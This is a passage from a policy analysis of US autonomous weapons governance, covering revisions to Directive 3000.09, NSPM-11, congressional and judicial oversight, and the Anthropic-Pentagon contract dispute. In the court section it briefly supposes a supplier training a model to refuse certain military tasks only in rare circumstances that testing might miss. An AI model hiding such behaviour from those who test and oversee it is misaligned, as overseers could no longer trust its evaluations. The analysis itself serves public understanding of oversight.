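Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, examined the changes line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and thought the rule on modified weapons was particularly consequential. Under that rule, a weapon needs fresh approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. The new limit on area also prevents the department from fielding a weapon with no geographic bounds. The new record of exemptions could matter just as much,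 because it makes programmes check whether their weapon needs approval before they skip the approval process.

The 2023 text applies the five principles the department adopted for all its AI in 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable", for example, means that people can switch off a system that starts behaving in unintended ways. The principles add to the older rules, but they are broad, and the directive leaves officials to turn them into requirements that engineers can test.

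The looser exemptions have more obvious effects. In 2012 a supervised defensive weapon was exempt from senior approval only if it was on the crewed ship or at the base it defended. Scharre explains that this let people shut down a faulty weapon by hand. Since 2023 an exempt weapon can be elsewhere on the network. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could still fire if a network failure cut off its distant supervisor. That could save a base if an enemy jams its communications before a missile attack, but it could also kill people by mistake, as Patriot air-defence batteries did in 2003. The directive does not settle whether a weapon that nobody can reach is still "operator-supervised".

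The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, and Scharre points out that it is not limited to fast or massed attacks. The Navy could now put a supervised gun like the Phalanx on an uncrewed ship without the three officials' approval, which the 2012 rules would have required.

The 2012 directive let the Deputy Secretary waive everything on the officials' checklist except the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, so the Deputy Secretary can now also waive the officials' duty to verify, before development and again before fielding, that the review has taken place. The services must still arrange the review itself under another part of the directive. The new wording also appears to let any one of the four officials request a waiver, whereas the 2012 text could be read as requiring a joint request from three.

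Most commentators thought that the 2023 revision changed the procedure more than the policy. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", and the Department of Defense said in its announcement that it made the revision partly to meet its own deadlines for updating directives. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, thought it provided clarity without substantial changes. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old text required a review without explaining how to start one, and in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. Programme managers can now ask the working group about the review process.

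A clearer procedure can also make it easier to get a weapon approved. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers". Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it helped the United States develop autonomous weapons and was "not a policy of self-restraint". This criticism seems fair, though a review doesn't restrain development either if nobody knows how to start it. The 2023 text is stricter about autonomous weapons meant for attack, which still need approval, and more permissive about defensive ones, more of which are now exempt.

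### The update that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The White House wanted the update to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify which clauses to change or use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

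The memorandum's general policies could lead to a looser or a stricter directive. Agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI, which could mean fewer approvals. They must also ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. If the Pentagon copied that definition into the directive and applied it strictly, the rules for drones that fly beyond radio contact could be tougher than those in the 2023 text. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observed that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for AI.

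A week after the President signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment. Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that don't malfunction, but that gives civilians less protection, because a weapon could be reliable enough for its users and still harm bystanders by mistake.

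Three months after the deadline, there is no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the date or finished a text without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the rules could be secret. The defence committees in Congress might know more than the public, since the Secretary must notify them of any change. The 2023 directive should remain in force until it is replaced, because it has no expiry date and the President ordered an update without suspending it.

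The Pentagon has meanwhile made other plans for autonomous weapons. In November it issued a corrected version of its guidance on approving counter-drone weapons faster (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the services' scattered drone programmes. It plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). None of the deadlines in that article concerns Directive 3000.09.

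The 2023 directive applies to every part of the department, so it would bind the new command. But it names the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies as the bodies that submit weapons for approval. If the new command gets similar powers to develop and buy weapons, an update would need to make clear who submits its weapons.

### Proposals for new definitions

Most of these rules depend on the difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and there are several ideas for redrawing it. Just Security favours keeping the existing categories, which have the advantage of being familiar to programme managers, and updating their wording. One gap in the wording is how long an operator's choice of target lasts. The directive could state, for example, that a drone stops being semi-autonomous if its target group has scattered and no operator has confirmed the targets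 again.

Caton's suggestion to judge autonomy by function and setting, described earlier, would be a bigger change. It would suit the anti-ship missile, whose category depends on how the officer uses it. But the 2023 text already provides much of the benefit by requiring approval for any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless a defensive exemption applies.

Some people want Congress to settle the role of humans by statute. Horowitz told NOTUS that this was a good subject for legislation. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would extend the directive's standard to planning software that now seems to fall outside it. The standard would remain vague, however, because the bill does not explain what that judgment would involve. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon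 to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the detail to the department, according to the Arms Control Association.

The 2023 directive changed the definition of "target selection" from the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged" to the "identification" of a target "for engagement". It also lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify "potential targets" by itself. A machine that marks a vehicle as a potential target is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it identified the same vehicle for engagement. The 2012 wording made it clearer that selecting a target means deciding to attack it, so whoever rewrites the definitions should look closely at this one.

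## Who in the US government can say that the condition has been met?

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior Pentagon officials decide whether an autonomous weapon has met the conditions for development and fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption or a waiver. The lawyers and testers who advise them also work for the Pentagon. The President and the Secretary of Defense can overrule any of them or change their instructions. Congress can change the law but has not given itself a vote on each weapon, and a court is unlikely to consider a weapon before anyone has used it.

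### The President and the Pentagon's leaders

The President can forbid an autonomous weapon, order the department to rewrite its policy, and replace the officials who apply it. But a President cannot cancel a statute by memorandum or release the country from the law of war, so ordering the department to field an unlawful weapon would not make the weapon lawful. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 but took no position on any of the questions the Air Force had listed in 2009.

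The Secretary can tighten or loosen the directive and cancel a weapon the reviewers have approved. Pete Hegseth, who has held the post since January 2025, has largely pushed for speed, most clearly in the January 2026 AI strategy. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but the department does not appear to have announced any waiver.

The January strategy may have opened a second way around the senior review. Its Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, and the review is one of these. Under the directive, only the Deputy Secretary can grant waivers, so a careful lawyer would probably conclude that the board cannot act alone. But the Secretary outranks the deputy and could decide otherwise.

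All three reviewers have to agree, so any one of them can hold up a weapon unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, the working group that advises them includes representatives of the General Counsel and the director of operational testing. Legal or testing doubts should therefore reach the reviewers. As of 2019, no weapon had needed the review, and the department does not seem to have announced an approval or a refusal since.

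### The lawyers

The General Counsel, a civilian appointed by the President, is the department's chief legal officer and can settle disagreements among its lawyers. Military lawyers do much of the legal work on individual weapons. Each service's top uniformed lawyer is its judge advocate general, and the Army issues its reviews on that officer's behalf. Under the directive, finding a weapon unlawful should stop the weapon.

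Federal law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent legal advice that judge advocates general give to the leaders of their services, but it does not guarantee that those officers will keep their jobs. On 21 February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was seeking new judge advocates general for the Army, Navy and Air Force. He removed the officers who held the post in the Army and the Air Force; the Navy's had retired about two months earlier. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks".

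A Secretary is entitled to advisers he trusts, and military lawyers can be too cautious, for example by treating a policy preference as a legal rule. But the removed lawyers' successors know what happened to them and may hesitate to tell the same Secretary that a weapon is unlawful. No public evidence shows that this has changed the outcome of any weapons review. Lawyers well below the top write most of the reviews, and a plainly unlawful weapon would probably still fail. Any effect is more likely in close cases, such as whether a munition with a 2% error rate is indiscriminate, and the files on those cases are secret.

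The services may also have fewer lawyers to spare. In September 2025 Hegseth approved lending up to 600 of them to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. The Pentagon has since been reviewing its whole legal system. The House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require notice before the department carries out changes recommended by a special review panel. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's version of the defence bill, would require annual reports on the review's findings. The House bill also sets requirements for removing certain generals and admirals, while the Senate bill would require the department to notify Congress when certain generals and admirals leave early.

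### The test office

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because it wanted someone other than a weapon's buyers to judge whether the weapon worked. The director must approve the test plan before a major programme can start operational testing, and must report the results to the Secretary and Congress before full production can start. The director can therefore delay a weapon by rejecting a poor test plan. But the Defense Department may still buy a weapon that the director has found ineffective, and many drones cost too little to count as major programmes.

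On 28 May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous government staff, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that no statute required, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services' own test organisations still run most of the trials, but the office has fewer people to check whether those trials are realistic. Checking trials of an autonomous weapon takes skill, because testers have to anticipate what might confuse it, such as a harvester that looks like a tank, whether the confusion is accidental or created by an enemy.

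According to the Arms Control Association, the department then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027. The Senate's bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work against adaptive enemies in realistic conditions. If Congress accepted both, the office would take on this large new job with about half its former staff and a third of its previous budget.

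### A condition the department sets for itself

The Department of Defense writes the conditions in the directive, judges whether a weapon has met them, and can waive the senior review. Its reviewers could decide that setting a drone's area and hours of operation is enough human judgment in a city. The department could adopt this reading without changing the directive's text, and outsiders who thought it a poor one would have no authority to correct it.

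One reply is that executive departments normally make and waive their own policies. These policies often go beyond the law, and departments would set fewer of them if they could never make exceptions. The reviewers also have good reason to be careful, because an unreliable weapon may kill American troops. Apart from the directive, commanders must obey the law of war whether or not the Deputy Secretary has waived a review, and a court-martial can try those who commit crimes.

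This reply is right about the law but places too much confidence in the policy. The Food and Drug Administration also writes detailed rules, judges applications and grants exceptions, but its applicants are separate companies that can sue if they lose, and injured patients can sue the companies. When the Navy asks the under secretaries to approve a weapon, the applicant and the judges all work for the same Secretary, who may already have said that he wants the weapon quickly.

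The commander's duty to obey the law is also least useful where the law is unclear. A commander who wants to know whether one proportionality judgment can cover six hours of attacks will consult the department's manual or a military lawyer, so the answer comes from the department either way. Letting the department judge whether it has met a condition works reasonably well for factual matters, such as whether operators can switch a weapon off, because mistakes tend to become apparent. It works much less well for the disputed legal questions that were originally deferred.

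### What the Pentagon has to tell Congress

Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a series of provisions in the annual defence authorisation acts. Because these acts almost always pass, legislators attach many other measures to them.

Section 251 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. If Hegseth had signed a new text on the President's deadline of 3 September, the committees should have heard by 3 October, even if the public had not.

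Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires the yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons. It doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons, so the reports may not show which programmes were kept semi-autonomous to avoid the senior review.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the Secretary 30 days to notify the committees of a waiver. The notice must include the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The section also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the department could not avoid these requirements by renaming the policy. It adds legal reviews to the yearly reports, which should let the committees see whether lawyers as well as senior officials have examined a weapon.

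These laws partly answer a complaint that Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, made in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). Tsotniashvili said the executive branch could reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise Pentagon directives without congressional approval. The executive branch still needs no approval, but it can no longer lawfully hide a revision or a waiver from the defence committees. However, none of the three sections clearly requires officials to give notice when they reinterpret "appropriate levels of human judgment" more loosely than before.

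The notice can also come weeks after soldiers start using the weapon. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review of a drone on 1 March, the committees might not hear until 31 March. Members who objected could hold a hearing, issue a subpoena or try to cut the programme's money. Congress can also restrict an individual official's funds. Two sections of the Senate's bill would limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the senior reviewers.

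A single senator has less power. In the June letter on the directive, Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff to analyse civilian harm, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons crossing their territory. He asked for answers by 26 June but could not compel them.

Congress has sometimes told the department to write standards, too. The 2026 act created a steering committee, led by the Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to propose ways of keeping "appropriate human decision-making" as AI advances. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee had met its April deadline for starting work, though the law did not require an announcement. Its report is due on 31 January 2027. The same act requires a standard way of assessing the department's AI models, but the assessments are not due until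 January 2028. They are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting program used by 40 analysts could be exempt.

### The House and Senate bills for fiscal year 2027

Both chambers now want to go beyond notice. The table compares their bills.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon updates its directive | Existing review becomes a legal requirement |
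| Human role | Pentagon works out the details | Operators must be able to supervise, intervene and take manual control |
| Planning software | Policy must cover tools that influence decisions on force | Rules cover AI capabilities as well as weapons |
| Records | Reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Records of how systems select targets; a repository of failures and near misses |

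The extension to mission planning would cover targeting programs that don't fire weapons themselves, which the directive leaves out. The House committee's plan, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called it a "big change" and said the Pentagon had used AI heavily to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Experts from different fields check one another's work on human planning teams, but software that does the same work may not show how it reached its answer. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but thought Congress would struggle to loosen the restrictions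 quickly enough as the software improved.

One strike in that war shows why the extension matters and what it might miss. According to Small Wars Journal, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had relied on old information from when the school was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. If so, reviewers who examined only Maven's algorithms could have approved it. To find the problem, they would also have had to ask who kept the database up to date and how an analyst would notice that an entry was ten years old.

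The Senate text is more detailed about weapons. It largely follows a U.S. Senate (2026) bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which sorts systems into two levels by the risk they pose to human life if they fail. Level 1 systems pose little or no risk, and level 2 systems pose a moderate to high risk. The levels would help to separate a supply robot from an armed drone. They do less to settle how much human judgment a particular weapon needs, because nearly every lethal weapon seems to belong in level 2. A ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts vehicles in a city would probably both be level 2.

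The Senate bill would also ban outright the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. These bans are easier to apply than the rule on human judgment because they do not depend on the word "appropriate".

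Several members of Congress introduced stricter or more specific bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require a top official to approve autonomous weapons, and AI that supports lethal targeting, in writing before deployment. Congress would get 15 days' notice before deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours afterwards. This timing is much better than the waiver law's. However, the notice requirement covers only the first deployment of a "category" of AI, so if a category is defined broadly, the military could deploy later weapons in it without notifying Congress again.

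Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would put a joint senior review into law and make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. It would also bar an uncrewed weapon that loses contact with its operator from attacking targets nobody had selected. This is the clearest limit in any of the bills and the most burdensome for the armed forces, which want autonomous weapons largely because enemies jam radio links. Under this rule, a drone that lost its signal could finish an attack on a tank already selected but could not look for another.

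Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would make the test office publish its standards for AI in autonomous weapons, so outsiders could at least see what the Pentagon tests for. In July, Representative Don Beyer proposed the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which would write human command responsibility into the permanent military code. Under Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills, the officials who approve a weapon would still work for the Pentagon.

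The Senate committee added large parts of Kelly's bill to the defence bill, which it approved 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, objecting to its $1.15 trillion cost and to the President's conduct over Iran. The full House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The Senate's version then failed to reach the floor on a vote of 50 to 46, because a bill usually needs 60 votes at that stage. Negotiators can still work from the committee's text. They had not finished by 6 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged them to agree on a final bill in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), and no agreed text appears to have become public by early December. Until one becomes law, the human judgment standard and the senior review are based only on the directive.

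### Why a court is unlikely to rule first

To sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. A general fear of an autonomous weapon is not enough, and a person it might really target probably lives abroad and does not know it exists. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their own messages. The same reasoning would defeat most challenges to a secret weapon.

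A lawsuit may fail even when the target is named. In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a court in Washington to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen who was reportedly on a government kill list. The judge dismissed the case, partly because the father could not sue on his adult son's behalf and partly because the decision to target him belonged to the political branches. An American drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in 2011.

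A plaintiff would also need a legal rule that a judge can enforce. Courts seldom enforce a department's internal policy for the benefit of outsiders, so a breach of Directive 3000.09 would probably not be enough. A statute would help more, but perhaps not much more. Environmental groups used statutes to win limits on the Navy's sonar training to protect whales, but in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy had challenged. The Court gave great weight to senior officers' judgment about what training they needed, and it would probably be at least as reluctant to second-guess them about a weapon.

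Judges have good reasons for this caution. They would have to use secret test results to predict how a weapon will behave in battles that have not happened, and a mistake could leave a ship without a defence. After an attack, a court-martial could examine a decision that a commander had actually made. Civilian victims would still struggle to sue, because the law that lets people sue the United States for negligence excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. A company that loses a Pentagon contract can show a concrete loss much more easily, but the judge would rule on how the department treated the company, not on whether the weapon was lawful.

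## Can a company that supplies AI impose its own condition?

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered the models too unreliable. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts, and Anthropic sued. By early December the company had won in one federal court and lost in another. Neither court had to decide whether any weapon was lawful.

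Anthropic refused to allow its AI in fully autonomous weapons until certain conditions were met. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But he thought that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them and that the guardrails they need did not yet exist. Anthropic would apparently decide when to lift the restriction, but it set no deadline and did not specify how reliable a model would have to be, a gap also found in the Air Force's 2009 plan.

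### The contract terms and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model that can analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). As of April 2026 the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of the most advanced models in autonomous weapons, so the dispute concerned a possible future use.

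The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Anthropic had given the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But the terms had always prohibited two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping either use.

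In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months. In January Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

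Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential. A department can depend on a product and distrust the company that makes it, so the threats are not strictly contradictory. But a department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the company it suspected to keep supplying it.

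Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the formal letter that followed was narrower and affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

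### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage of a system, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
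| Early ruling | 26 March: temporary block on the government's actions | 8 April: no suspension of the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won on nearly all claims | 25 September: the Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April ruling undid the March one. That is a mistake, because the two rulings concerned separate designations.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair process, and exceeded its authority under the statute. The government said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract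 that "we are very close here". She agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Washington court deferred more to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority did not think the word "manipulate" required a bad motive. It looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce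 limits that the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

The two courts' views of the facts are easier to reconcile than their readings of the law. Anthropic cannot change an installed model, but it could train the next one to refuse certain military tasks. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it and would probably notice a blanket refusal. It might miss a refusal that occurred only in rare circumstances, so the fear of a hidden restriction has some basis. But any supplier's model carries that risk, and a company that openly negotiates two restrictions seems less likely than most to add another secretly.

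On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to have become public by early December. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

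### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to the contract language the company published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction is much weaker than Anthropic's similar prohibition, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. An autonomous weapon that had passed the senior review might not breach the clause.

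OpenAI added other protections. It said that the contract referred to the policies in force at signing, so a later, looser directive should not widen the permission. It also planned to run its models only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and to keep control of its safety software. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the agreed "safety layer" "safety theater", but he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Keeping a model in the cloud makes it hard to use with a drone whose radio is being jammed, but is less of an obstacle if the drone has a good connection and can receive targets from the model in a data centre.

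News outlets reported in April that Google's classified agreement allows its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly includes a statement that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful uses" in February. The Pentagon also signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

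OpenAI and Google both obtained wording about autonomous weapons, but it depends on what the government requires or considers appropriate. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the government's lawyers approved the weapon.

### What "all lawful uses" means when the law is disputed

The phrase is easy to apply when everyone agrees on the law. Under it, the Pentagon could use a model to schedule aircraft repairs but not to plan a deliberate attack on a hospital full of patients.

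Suppose instead that the Pentagon wants a language model to choose targets for drones that will hunt enemy vehicles for six hours. Its lawyers might conclude that a commander can weigh the total expected harm against the total advantage before launch. The ICRC would require every possible strike to be proportionate. Both are serious readings of the law, and the contract does not specify which one applies. The Pentagon's lawyers would decide, probably in secret, and the supplier might never learn that the question had come up. In practice, "all lawful uses" therefore means all uses the customer's own lawyers consider lawful.

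A supplier that disagreed with the Pentagon's reading of the law of war could try to sue for breach of contract. It would first have to find out what the military had done, which Anthropic could not do from Claude's records. It would then have to persuade a judge to prefer its own reading, and judges have usually been reluctant to second-guess the military on such matters.

Customers usually decide for themselves whether their own conduct is lawful. An army does not ask a lorry manufacturer for a legal opinion before driving its lorries into battle. The phrase also leaves the law of war unchanged, but it removes any further limit the supplier wanted to add. Removing those limits matters most where the law is unsettled or silent, because a use that no rule forbids is ordinarily lawful.

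An action can be lawful but violate Pentagon policy. A commander who used an autonomous weapon without the senior review could breach Directive 3000.09 and still comply with an "all lawful uses" contract.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, which the phrase only partly covers. A model that hit vehicles almost at random would be unlawful to use, because nobody could direct it at a military target. But a model that usually chose the right targets might satisfy a government lawyer and still make too many mistakes for the company that built it. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance of Americans was instead that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. He accepted that some of this surveillance may be legal.

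### Should a supplier have a say?

The first argument for the government is accountability, because voters can remove a President who uses force badly but not a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that "military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief", not to a technology company, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If five suppliers each set their own limits, a commander would also have to remember what each model could do, and a limit that seemed harmless when the supplier wrote it might get soldiers killed.

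The Pentagon's best evidence on this point came from a meeting in December 2025. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said there that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. A crew under missile attack would not have time to do that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei denied wanting one. But even an occasional need for permission would give the company some influence over how the military fights.

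Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, put the government's case more narrowly. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of something mission-critical that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

The argument for the supplier is that refusing to sell something differs from commanding an army. Anthropic knows more than most of its customers about how its models fail, and the civilians who might die from those failures are not parties to the contract. The company also accepted that the Pentagon could go elsewhere. A writer for Lawfare argued that if Hegseth only wanted models available for all lawful uses, "all he had to do was take his business elsewhere".

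Both arguments are sound within limits, and they conflict less than the dispute suggests, because the government can decide how to use force while a company decides what to sell. The difficulty arises when the military depends on one supplier, since a refusal to sell can then determine what the military can do. Anthropic had been the only AI company approved for classified military use, according to The Next Web, so the Pentagon had some reason to worry in February, though it has had less since signing the other deals. Its dependence on Anthropic was a good reason to find more suppliers, but not to stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

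The appeal to elected government is also weaker because Congress had not legislated by April on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bills described earlier came partly in response to this dispute. Until one passes, executive branch officials will make most of these decisions.

### What NSPM-11 leaves to suppliers

The President's June memorandum, NSPM-11, turned the Pentagon's position into a wider policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable, weaken or "materially modify" an AI system the agency relies on, or block its use. The Next Web reported that a company could still do these things with the government's prior approval.

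This clause would not have directly affected Anthropic's two prohibitions, because the company had no technical way to enforce them. It could matter more to OpenAI, which arguably has the capability to prevent use if safety software it controls can block a military request. In that case, OpenAI could keep the safeguard only if the government, its customer, approved it.

A second clause requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can do so "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The law firm Crowell & Moring interpreted this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The quoted wording is narrower than that, since a single refusal during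 negotiations is hardly a repeated pattern. But agencies will decide what counts as a pattern, and few companies with a large contract will want to risk losing it to find out.

The memorandum also replaced a 2024 policy whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI outright, as EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) noted. A supplier that wanted one of those limits could previously ask the government to promise what its own rules already required, but would now have to ask for it as a concession.

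Suppliers can still refuse a contract, unless the government uses the Defense Production Act, and they can decline to offer their next model. Neither step would stop an autonomous weapon if a competitor is willing to supply a model, though the Pentagon might have to accept a worse one or wait longer. The Pentagon may find it harder to replace a supplier's test results than to find another willing supplier. Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions, and a company that has documented how often its model mistakes tractors for tanks can give that evidence to the officials who review the weapon.

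## What have states settled at the CCW, and what have they put off again?

A government or a supplier can decide only what its own weapons or models may do, so a common reading of the law of war requires agreement between states. They have sought one since 2014, mainly at the CCW in Geneva. They have agreed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that responsibility stays with people. In September 2026 they also agreed on a rough definition of an autonomous weapon. In November 2026 they put off until at least 2028 deciding whether any new rules will be legally binding.

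### What consensus does to a disputed question

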